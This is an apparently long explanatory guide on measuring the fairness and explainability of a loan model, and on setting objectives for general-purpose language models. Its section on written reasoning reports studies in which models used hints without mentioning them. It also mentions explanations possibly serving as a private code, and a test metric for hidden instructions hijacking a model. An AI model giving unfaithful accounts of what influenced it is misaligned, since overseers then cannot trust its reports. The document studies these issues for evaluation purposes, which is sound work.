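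The age groups are a harder case. Suppose the lender tolerates a five-point gap between them in both precision and true positive rate, and uses all of it to bring the false positive rates closer. Older applicants would have a precision of 67.5 per cent and a true positive rate of 72.5 per cent, and young applicants would have 72.5 and 67.5 per cent. The false positive rates would still be 8.7 per cent for older applicants and 17.1 per cent for young ones. If precision were ten points higher in both groups, the gap in false positive rates would fall to about four points. A better model can therefore ease the conflict, as the approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also implies.

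Bell and colleagues' experiments show less than their title suggests, because they chose the selections already knowing the outcomes. They reason that if a suitable selection exists, some model could make it, even if that model only looks up each person's number in a list, but such a model would be useless for new applicants. Even with the outcomes known, some searches found no suitable selection. In predicting results on one Ukrainian school exam, a gap of 6.4 points between boys and girls was already too large, partly because the outcome was rare.

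### Which error matters

When the definitions conflict, the model's use can help decide among them. If a school uses a model to offer tutoring, the harm falls on struggling students it misses, so equal true positive rates matter most. If a lender uses one to refuse loans, the harm falls on good borrowers who are wrongly flagged. Equal false positive rates matter more to these borrowers, who want to know how often people who would repay are refused. Equal precision matters more to the loan officer, who sees a flag and wants to know how often flags are right.

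I find this argument for giving priority to false positives persuasive, but a missed defaulter can suffer too, by receiving a loan that leads to years of debt. The same error can also hurt one group more than another. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives conditions under which equal false positive rates mean equal benefit for people with the same outcome. One condition is that the decision's value to them doesn't depend on their group. If older applicants have savings and younger ones don't, equal rates of wrong refusal still leave the younger applicants worse off.

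### The four-fifths rule

Many developers use the four-fifths rule, under which the disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80 per cent of the other group's. The loan model's ratio is 60 / 80, or 0.75, so the model fails the test.

The four-fifths rule comes from US employment law. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) traces it to guidelines on hiring tests that four federal agencies issued in 1978. A ratio below four-fifths generally counted as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer then had to show that its test was valid for the job. The agencies called the ratio a rule of thumb and used it to choose which cases to pursue. They said it was not meant for resolving individual complaints.

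US courts have generally declined to treat the four-fifths rule, which compares groups' selection rates, as the legal test for discrimination. A plaintiff usually begins with statistical evidence that a practice screens out a protected group, and a low ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient to show this. The employer can then answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, but the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

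Fairness is hard to measure partly because the ratio of hiring rates ignores sample size. In Raghavan and Kim's example, a firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, for a ratio of 0.67. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have found adverse impact against men. The same rates among 100 men and 100 women would be stronger evidence of a real difference, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

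The ratio can also hide a large difference. If a lender approves 96 per cent of older applicants and 80 per cent of young ones, the ratio is 0.83 and the lender passes, although it refuses young people five times as often.

Raghavan and Kim worry most about developers who use the ratio as a target while building a model. The lender in the example needs to approve 40 more applicants under 30 to reach 0.8. It could pick 40 flagged applicants at random, of whom about 28 would default. This would raise the ratio but leave most of the new borrowers worse off. Before release, developers have information that a court usually lacks, such as the model's errors in each group, so they have little reason to rely on selection rates alone.

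The rule's official standing is now in doubt. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency for job discrimination, plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Federal agencies have also stopped enforcing claims of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission joined them in August. In October, two organisations sued over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's cuts to fair-lending rules, their lawyers announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

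### Small and overlapping groups

All the figures so far treat the rates as exact. If a test includes 50 good borrowers from some subgroup and the model correctly clears 40 of them, the score is 80 per cent and the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be 70 or 90 per cent. For a margin of two points, the lender would need about 1,540 good borrowers from that subgroup.

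Testing more groups makes this worse. NIST suggests breaking results down by attributes such as race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability and region. Even with only two categories for each of these six attributes, there are 64 combinations. A sample of 10,000 loans would then average 156 loans and about 16 defaulters per combination. If the lender tested each combination separately at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a model with no real disparities would still fail about three of the tests.

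Leaving out the combinations can hide real differences, however. Suppose the four groups in this table are equally large.

| False positive rate | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 30 or over | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Both | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The model shows no gap when tested by age or by sex alone, but it wrongly flags young women twice as often as young men. Bell and colleagues also show that base rates usually differ more between combined groups, such as young women and young men, than between the broad ones, which makes definitions of fairness harder to reconcile.

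The lender can pool several years of loans for small groups and decide in advance which few combinations to test formally. It can still check the other combinations for large gaps, as long as it treats a gap as a reason to collect more data and not as a finding.

### When the lender doesn't know the group

The lender has dates of birth but may have no record of ethnicity or disability. Removing such attributes from a model's inputs doesn't make the model fair, because other inputs, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encodings, can reveal them. The length of a credit history, for example, is a good indication of age. If the lender also removes the attribute from its records, the model stays the same, but the lender can no longer test it for fairness.

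Some organisations guess the missing attribute, for instance from surnames and addresses. Suppose the guess is right 80 per cent of the time in each of two equally large groups, and the true false positive rates are 20 and 7.5 per cent. The lender would measure 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 17.5 per cent in one group and 10 per cent in the other, a gap of 7.5 points when the true gap is 12.5. This calculation assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to flags. If the model also uses addresses, that assumption may fail, and the measured gap could be too small or too large.

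People also disagree about whether organisations should hold demographic data at all. Since 1966 the EEOC had required larger US employers to report the race and sex of their workers each year. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify, while former Democratic commissioners said that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding discrimination. In December the commission voted 2–1 to end the requirement, as Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. Those reports cover workforces, not models, but a lender faces the same choice, because it can't check its model for gaps between groups of applicants if it doesn't identify those groups.

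Even when the group data are complete, the outcome labels may be wrong. A test for equal error rates measures errors against the recorded defaults, so it can't detect bias in how branch staff recorded them.

### Bias tests for language models

Comparing error rates across groups requires an outcome that someone can check. A lender can check whether a loan was repaid, but a chatbot explaining mortgages to a 25-year-old could give many acceptable answers. The chatbot also often doesn't know the user's age. It may serve the user well while describing other people in demeaning terms, in which case the harmed group isn't among its users. Group error rates still apply when a language model makes a checkable decision, such as sorting loan applications into likely and unlikely defaults.

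For other uses, developers often rely on short tests, roughly like StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, in which a model chooses between a stereotyped sentence and another one. These tests are easy to run and repeat. But a model that avoids a familiar stereotype in them may still give young customers more discouraging advice than other customers over a long conversation.

A low bias score is useful only if it predicts behaviour in realistic use. To check this, a team could rank ten models by their scores on a short bias test, then have each model carry out tasks such as advising customers or writing references. Raters would count the differences in how each model treats each group, and the team would rank the models again by those counts. With only ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 between the two rankings could easily be chance. Older research gives little reason to assume a strong link.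 Of the 367 fairness measures that Rismani and colleagues found, 321 assessed a model or its output, and the papers they reviewed contained little documentation of how the measures relate to harms that users experience.

A paired test is more informative for a particular product. Suppose the lender has a chatbot that answers questions about loans. Testers write 400 realistic conversations in two versions that differ only in the customer's stated age. Raters, who can't see the age, mark any answer that discourages the customer from applying. The chatbot discourages only the younger customer in 36 pairs and only the older one in 16. If age made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 100.

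This test is a simple form of individual fairness. Nobody has to define *d* for every pair of customers, because each pair is identical apart from an attribute that the lender has agreed should not matter. Real customers of different ages also phrase their questions differently, though, and the paired test can't detect a chatbot that responds worse to the way young people write.

### A fairness objective for the loan model

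The lender already has a commercial reason to catch defaulters and avoid useless flags. It has less reason to care which good borrowers it refuses, so the fairness objective should focus on them:

"Testers shall evaluate the model on loans not used in training, including at least 1,000 to good borrowers under 30. The model shall wrongly flag no more than 12 per cent of good borrowers in either age group. The two rates shall differ by no more than two percentage points, and the test shall rule out a gap of more than four points with 95 per cent one-sided confidence. The lender shall use the same cut-off for everyone. Testers shall also report each group's true positive rate, precision and approval rate, and the false positive rate for each combination of age and sex, all with margins of error."

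The 12 per cent limit prevents the lender from closing the gap by treating older applicants worse. In the example with 2,000 applicants, the lender could do this by wrongly flagging another 100 good older applicants, which would raise their false positive rate to 20 per cent and help nobody. The four-point condition prevents the lender from passing by luck on a small sample. With 1,000 good young borrowers, the standard error is about one point, so a model that just meets the two-point limit also meets this condition.

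Some would reject the choice of a common cut-off. Hardt and colleagues' own method for equalising error rates uses different cut-offs for different groups. That could close the gap without a new model, but two applicants with the same predicted risk would then get different decisions because of their ages. With a common cut-off, the developers have to find better information about young applicants, and they may not succeed. A model that misses the objective should not pass the release gate.

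A model that passes will still treat the groups differently in other ways. With true and false positive rates of 70 and 10 per cent in both groups, the lender would approve 78 per cent of older applicants and 66 per cent of young ones. Someone who believes in equal selection rates would still object, and the objective guarantees only that they can see these figures. The objective also doesn't cover ethnicity, the interest rates borrowers pay, or whether young people default more often because they earn too little to keep up payments in a bad month. Because the test uses past loans, it leaves out everyone the lender refused, as well as young people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

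## Why is explainability hard to measure?

The lender's fairness objective limits how often the model wrongly flags good borrowers under 30, but it tells a 26-year-old whom the model has flagged nothing about her own case. Suppose she asks for a reason, and the lender's software answers that her missed payments raised her predicted probability of default by 20 percentage points. Testers could examine three qualities of this answer:

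- Faithfulness: did the missed payments really have that effect on the model's prediction?
- Understanding: can a loan officer who has read the answer tell what the model would have predicted without the missed payments?
- Usefulness: do officers who see such answers make better decisions?

A printout of every calculation in a loan model would be a faithful explanation, but no loan officer could follow it. "She was refused because of her poor payment record" is easy to understand, but false if the model relied on her postcode. Even an explanation that is both faithful and clear might not change which applicants officers approve or refuse.

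### How researchers came to evaluate explanations

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. A machine that sorts letters by postal code doesn't need them. A lender, for example, wants its model to be fair but can't list every form of unfairness in advance. An explanation may help someone notice a form that no test covers. The paper criticizes researchers for mostly judging explanations by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposes three levels of evaluation.

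| Level | Who takes part | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the real job | Loan officers decide on applications with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | Lay people with a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to remove the flag |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the features that each explanation mentions |

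The last level is the cheapest to run, but it relies on a proxy. Counting features is informative only if experiments with people have shown that shorter explanations work better for this kind of task, so Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using such proxies mainly after those experiments have been done.

Researchers have often introduced explanation methods without testing how well they work. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computing conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three offered only examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested the method with users. The review also collected twelve properties of a good explanation from earlier literature, which many evaluators now use as a checklist.

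| Property | Question about the loan model's explanation |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Does it match what the model did? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
| Consistency | Does the same application always get the same explanation? |
| Continuity | Do nearly identical applications get similar explanations? |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why the model flagged her instead of clearing her? |
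| Covariate complexity | Does it use ideas people know, such as income? |
| Compactness | Is it short enough to take in? |
| Composition | Is the layout clear? |
| Confidence | Does it show how certain the prediction or the explanation is? |
| Context | Does it suit the reader, who may be an applicant, an officer or an auditor? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the reader already knows? |
| Controllability | Can the reader explore it, for instance by entering another income? |

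Some of these properties conflict, most obviously completeness and compactness. Correctness and coherence are easy to confuse. Suppose the software flags a well-paid applicant and gives "very low income" as the reason. An officer would find this implausible. But if the web form had sent her monthly income where the model expected a yearly figure, the explanation would accurately describe the model's reasoning and expose a fault. Officers asked to rate explanations would still give it a low score.

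### A feature-removal test, step by step

Most tests of faithfulness examine feature attributions, which divide a prediction among the inputs. The loan model gives the 26-year-old a 50 per cent probability of default and a typical borrower 10 per cent, so the explanation has 40 percentage points to distribute. Testers can check it like this:

1. They replace her missed payments with the typical borrower's value, leave everything else alone and run the model again. The prediction falls to 28 per cent, a drop of 22 points.
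2. They restore the missed payments and do the same for each of the other features.
3. They compare the drops with the attributions.
4. They repeat the test for several hundred applicants and average the results.

| Feature | Attribution, in points | Drop after removal, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 22 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 9 |
| Income | 6 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 2 | 1 |

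The correlation between the two columns is 0.93. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a score of this kind, which runs from −1 to 1. Another metric, infidelity, treats the attributions as predictions of how much the output will change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives its definition, which in simplified form is

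infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

For this applicant, infidelity is (4 + 9 + 16 + 1) / 4, or 7.5. If the software doubled every attribution, the correlation would still be 0.93, but infidelity would rise to about 141. The lender should therefore use infidelity if it tells applicants how many points each feature added. A correlation may be enough if the lender only shows them which features mattered more.

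Both metrics are flawed because they can test the model on impossible inputs. After the first step, the applicant's file shows no missed payments, but it may still list her most recent missed payment as two months ago. No real borrower has such a file, so the model never learned what to predict for one. The 22-point drop could reflect how much missed payments matter to the model, or it could be an erratic response to a contradictory file.

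Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was right 76.7 per cent of the time on intact photographs, but only 0.5 per cent of the time after they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each one. New classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent accuracy. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the original classifier had failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like them.

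Their remedy, remove-and-retrain, deletes the supposedly important features from all the data, trains a new model, and then measures its accuracy. They checked it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the useless features as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features in that order, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features. On real photographs, several popular explanation methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

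After retraining, however, the test measures a different model from the one that flagged the applicant. If her income can be worked out from her tax payments, a new model could do well without the income field even though the old one depended on it. The test also favours explanations that mark solid patches for removal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that one kind of blurring improved explanations' scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring an explanation can't add information about the model. On bird photographs, removing random pixels covering half the image left a retrained classifier 71 per cent accurate, while removing one random rectangle of the same size left it 28 per cent accurate.

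The results also depend on the value that replaces a removed feature. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier study in which changing this value changed the ranking of six explanation methods. For the lender, removing "debt" could mean setting it to zero, to the average or to a similar applicant's debt, and each choice could favour a different method.

### Explanations that barely depended on the model

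Another approach is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. For two methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, the highlighted pixels hardly changed even after the classifier had lost everything it had learned. The highlights looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector can do without a model. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test because their highlights did change.

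The team also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, so the classifiers could only memorise the answers, and again found explanations that looked plausible. The lender could run this check by training a copy of its model on records that shuffle which borrowers defaulted. If the software gave applicants the same reasons under both models, those reasons would not describe what the real model had learned about default.

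Later work cast doubt on the randomisation test's results for particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that explanations made of pure noise score very well, because noise never resembles other noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues also covered parts of the image and measured the effect, and guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients. A method that fails the randomisation test needs a closer look, but the test can't rank the methods that pass.

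Interpretability methods can still produce seemingly meaningful findings from a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent activity related to emotion because they had not corrected for the number of statistical comparisons. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple classifier could partly distinguish favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones using the model's internal signals. The paper recommends comparing every finding with what the same method finds in a randomised network.

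### Methods that disagree

Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they often encountered such conflicts. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another.

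The team turned these complaints into metrics. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. If one explanation lists missed payments, debt and income, and the other lists missed payments, income and postcode, their feature agreement is two-thirds. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists, so here it is one-third.

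Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to several models and datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of 1,000 German loan applications, possibly because it has 20 features and the COMPAS data have seven. When the team showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

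Researchers can now explain much of this disagreement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace it to choices that users rarely see, such as how to define a feature's absence. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes it mainly to interactions and correlations between features.

Suppose, for example, that the loan model receives an applicant's rent and postcode, which are so closely correlated that either one reveals the other, but uses only the rent. Her rent raises the prediction from 10 to 30 per cent. A feature's Shapley value, the basis of the popular SHAP methods, is the average amount it adds to the prediction when the features are revealed one at a time, taken over every possible order.

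| What the method does with a feature it has not revealed | Rent | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Fills it in from other borrowers at random | 20 points | 0 points |
| Infers it from the features already revealed | 10 points | 10 points |

In the second row, the postcode gets 20 points if it comes first and none if it comes second, for an average of 10. If the applicant asks whether her postcode counted against her, the answer is no under one method and yes under the other. The first method describes the model's arithmetic, which is probably what she wants to know. The second describes the information each feature carries, which may interest an auditor looking for proxies for ethnicity.

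*XALIGN* (2026) suggests treating agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to investigate. This is a sensible way to flag problems, but methods that share a hidden assumption can agree and all be misleading. Changing the model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models with matching predictions can receive different SHAP explanations. After a routine retraining, the lender could refuse the same applicant for a different stated reason, and each reason could be faithful to the model it explains.

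### Is there a true explanation to score against?

Researchers can test a model's predictions of loan defaults against the loans' actual outcomes, but they have no record of which features mattered to the model against which to test an explanation. Hooker and colleagues point out that if people already knew which features mattered, they would not need to estimate them.

One option is to test explanation methods on models whose workings are known. Testers could write a scoring rule that adds five points for each missed payment and ignores postcode, then check whether the explanation software recovers it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) applies this kind of ground-truth evaluation to tabular data. There is little reason to trust a method on a complicated model if it fails on a simple known rule, though a method that passes may still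 fail on the complicated model. Testers could also train a model on data generated from a known rule, but this gives weaker evidence than writing the rule into the model, because the trained model may learn something else.

Even complete knowledge of a model leaves some questions open, as the postcode example shows. Suppose another applicant has a bankruptcy and six missed payments, and either would be enough for a flag. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one feature at a time will show no effect from either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and argues that it is common inside neural networks, where several pathways can each produce the same behaviour.

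The lender can avoid part of this difficulty by making narrower claims. Nobody can test the claim "Missed payments were 50 per cent of the reason" until somebody defines the percentage, but anyone with the model can test "The model would not have flagged you if you had missed no payments" by running the model on a realistic version of the file without the missed payments.

The lender could also use a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a one-page scoring sheet. The explanation would then automatically be faithful to the model, though the lender might have to accept more errors. It would still have to test whether officers understood the sheet and made better decisions with it.

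### What happens when people use explanations

Experiments with people give little reason to assume that being able to predict a model's output helps people use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and the researchers either showed or hid how it weighed them. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model and its weights were best at guessing its output, but they were no better at following it when it was right. People who could see the weights of either model were worse at correcting its large mistakes, and the researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them.

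Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations improve how well people and AI systems work together. People judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right.

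Trust can rise while decisions get worse. In an invented example, officers review 100 flagged applications, 44 of which would end in default.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags accepted, of 44 | 31 | 37 |
| Wrong flags accepted, of 56 | 22 | 31 |
| All flags accepted | 53 | 68 |
| Correct decisions | 65 | 62 |

A survey would probably find that officers trusted the model more with explanations, and the lender might count that as success.

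Explanations can help when they make mistakes easier to spot. In five experiments with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on its wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. Similarly, a loan officer can compare "the model used a yearly income of £2,100" with a payslip, but "Income: +6 points" is much harder to check.

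Experts also struggle with explanation tools. Krishna and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists did not understand popular ones well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. Yet only about one-third of the transparency measures that Rismani and colleagues collected assess how people interact with a system's output.

### Whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer

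Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be an accurate record of how they reached the answer, though readers can easily take it for one. In a test published in 2025, Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. The reasoning did so in 25 per cent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1, after a correction for answers that would have changed by chance.

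The lender could use the same design if a language model wrote its loan recommendations. Suppose testers add "the branch manager expects this applicant to default" to 400 files, and 80 recommendations change from approval to refusal. When they rerun the files without the sentence, 10 change in the same direction. The sentence therefore accounts for about 70 of the changes. If the model's reasoning mentions the manager in 20 cases, it reveals the influence in 20 of about 70 cases, or about 29 per cent of the time.

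The models Anthropic tested are now several generations old, and they could easily use the hints without writing out their reasoning. In August 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints that models had to work through in several steps, and the written reasoning nearly always showed that the models had used them. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about complicated plans than about simple influences. A lender has more reason to worry about simple influences, because an applicant's age can sway a model without a long calculation.

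Newer research has also found that the tests can disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations that four language models wrote for common-sense questions. The metrics gave opposite results in 48 per cent of cases on average. A developer could therefore pass or fail a faithfulness objective depending on which metric it chose.

Some researchers try to bypass written reasoning by translating a model's internal signals into text. In a natural language autoencoder, one component describes the signals in words and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that accurate reconstruction is not enough, because the description might work as a private code between the two components, in which ordinary words stand for something else. The paper calls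 for tests that could refute a description. Researchers would use the description to predict what the model will do after they alter its internal signals, then check the prediction.

### Three ways to write the objective

A faithfulness objective for the loan model could read: "On 500 applications, the average correlation between attributions and measured drops shall be at least 0.8. Testers shall fix the typical borrower and the replacement values in advance, and use only altered files that a real borrower could have." Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist of the assumptions that users of attributions should report. Without these details, the lender could try several replacement values and report the best score.

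A task test measures usefulness directly. Like the checks on officers during operation, it uses files with a known wrong flag, but it also needs a comparison group. Suppose officers without explanations catch 210 of 300 seeded errors and officers with them catch 240 of 300. The improvement is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 300 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 300) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points, so the lower bound with 95 per cent one-sided confidence is about four points. The calculation treats the files as independent. If only six officers judged all 600, their personal habits could account for much of the difference, and the lender would need more officers. It should also include correct flags, because officers who overruled everything would catch every error. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a further comparison with explanations written by people, which would show how much room for improvement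 remains.

Graded transparency levels are the third option. IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, sets levels from 0 to 5 separately for groups such as users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, the levels run roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Accessible information about how the system works, with example scenarios |
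| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

An assessor can check these levels by looking at the product and its documents. The levels also suit the planning phase, because the lender can decide before anyone builds a model that officers need level 4. NIST similarly suggests metrics for whether people have access to the information they need. But an assessor who only checked that a button worked would not notice if it returned a plausible but false reason.

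| Objective | What a pass supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score of at least 0.8 | The attributions match the model's response to the chosen changes | Officers may misread them, or another reasonable metric may give a low score |
| Officers with explanations catch at least 75% of seeded errors, and significantly more than those without | The explanations help these officers with errors of this kind | The explanations may be partly false, and may not help with subtler errors |
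| Level 4 for loan officers | Officers can ask what the model would do in another case | The answers may be unfaithful or useless |

The task test should count most for loan officers, who use explanations to decide whether to overrule the model. Faithfulness matters more for refused applicants, because they may spend months trying to fix whatever the lender told them was wrong. The lender could also require the software to check each reason before sending it to an applicant. If the reason is "you would not have been flagged without the missed payments", the software would rerun the model without the missed payments and confirm that it no longer flags the applicant.

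Repeating the task test after every retraining would be expensive, so the lender could recompute the faithfulness score instead and bring the officers back only when the score falls or the format of the explanations changes. Before relying on this shortcut, the lender should compare several versions of the explanations and check that those with higher scores help officers catch more errors.

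## How are objectives written for general-purpose models?

The loan model performs one task, so the lender can test it on past loans similar to those it will handle. Suppose the lender also runs a chatbot that answers borrowers' questions using a large language model from an outside developer. The developer's other customers use the same model to write software, translate contracts and tutor children. A general-purpose model like this, built for many uses, needs different objectives.

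### One model, two sets of objectives

The developer can't take a random sample of the model's future uses because it doesn't know what they will be, so the model's average results depend on the mix of questions tested. Suppose the model gets 1 per cent of software questions and 10 per cent of loan questions wrong. If 95 per cent of the test questions concern software and the rest concern loans, the overall error rate is about 1.5 per cent. This is far below the 10 per cent that a lender should expect on loan questions.

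The outputs are also open-ended. A borrower who asks the chatbot "What happens if I skip my March payment?" could get any of hundreds of acceptable answers, so testers need written criteria for recognising a bad one.

The developer shares responsibility with the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use (here, the lender). If the chatbot quotes an old interest rate, the lender may have supplied an outdated document, or the model may have ignored the right one. The lender can find out which by asking again with the correct document attached. It is often unsettled who should then act. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people and lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until that work is done, the lender and the developer have to settle the question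 in their contract.

The table shows how the two companies might divide the work. All its figures are invented.

| Quality | Developer's objective, for every customer | Lender's objective, for its chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A new version does no worse than the last in any of 40 subject areas | At least 97% of answers to 1,000 real questions agree with the borrower's loan contract |
| Safety | The model gives no useful help with weapons in 3,000 varied attempts | The chatbot passes all 300 test borrowers who fear losing their home to a member of staff |
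| Security | Instructions hidden in documents take control in fewer than 5% of cases after 100 attempts | No test customer obtains another customer's balance in 3,000 attempts |
| Privacy | The model reproduces no passage of 50 tokens from a sample of private training documents | The lender deletes conversations after 90 days |

A model can meet the objectives in one column and still miss those in the other. A model that never helps with weapons can still misread a loan contract, and the lender can't repair a model that leaks its training data.

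ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's TEVV-Athlon as a four-stage method for organisations to build tests from their own objectives instead of using a standard test. OpenAI similarly advises businesses to start with a small team that has the authority to define what great performance means.

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives a sample objective for a system that summarises transcripts. The system should score at least 0.40 on ROUGE-L and at least 80 per cent for coherence on 1,000 held-out examples. ROUGE-L measures how far a text shares words, in the same order, with a reference text. This objective specifies a sample, metrics and thresholds, but ROUGE-L would be a poor choice for the lender. "You can skip March" and "You cannot skip March" share three of their four words and score 0.75, although they give a borrower opposite advice.

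OpenAI also recommends rerunning the tests after every change. For the lender, that includes changes the developer makes to the model, so the lender should stay on one version and switch to a new one only after the new version passes.

### Behaviour specifications

A behaviour specification describes how a model should act across all its uses. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) explains that it contains hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, and a larger number of defaults, which they can. For example, the model should refuse to help a user build a bomb, but it should generally agree to mock a user who asks for it, even though it avoids abuse by default. Some defaults, such as tone, can shift with the context, while others, such as objectivity, should change only when someone explicitly asks.

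OpenAI's description of a good rule nearly defines testability. A reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule, though some borderline cases will need judgement. A team can measure this agreement by having two people separately judge the same 200 answers and calculating Cohen's kappa.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI also retired most of the document's detailed guidance on style.

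The move from rules to judgement is smaller than it sounds. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the order of authority essentially unchanged. However, the instruction to control side effects, such as deleting files while tidying a folder, used to be a hard rule and is now a default that users can explicitly override. A tester who finds deleted files must therefore also check whether the user allowed the deletion.

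How well a team can test the new document varies with the kind of guidance.

| Guidance | Possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A hard rule, such as refusing to help build a bomb | Count violations in 3,000 attempts | The testers may miss the request that works |
| A default that needs an explicit override, such as objectivity | Ask the same question with a request to take a side, with only a hint of the user's opinion, and with neither | Somebody has to judge whether an answer is slanted |
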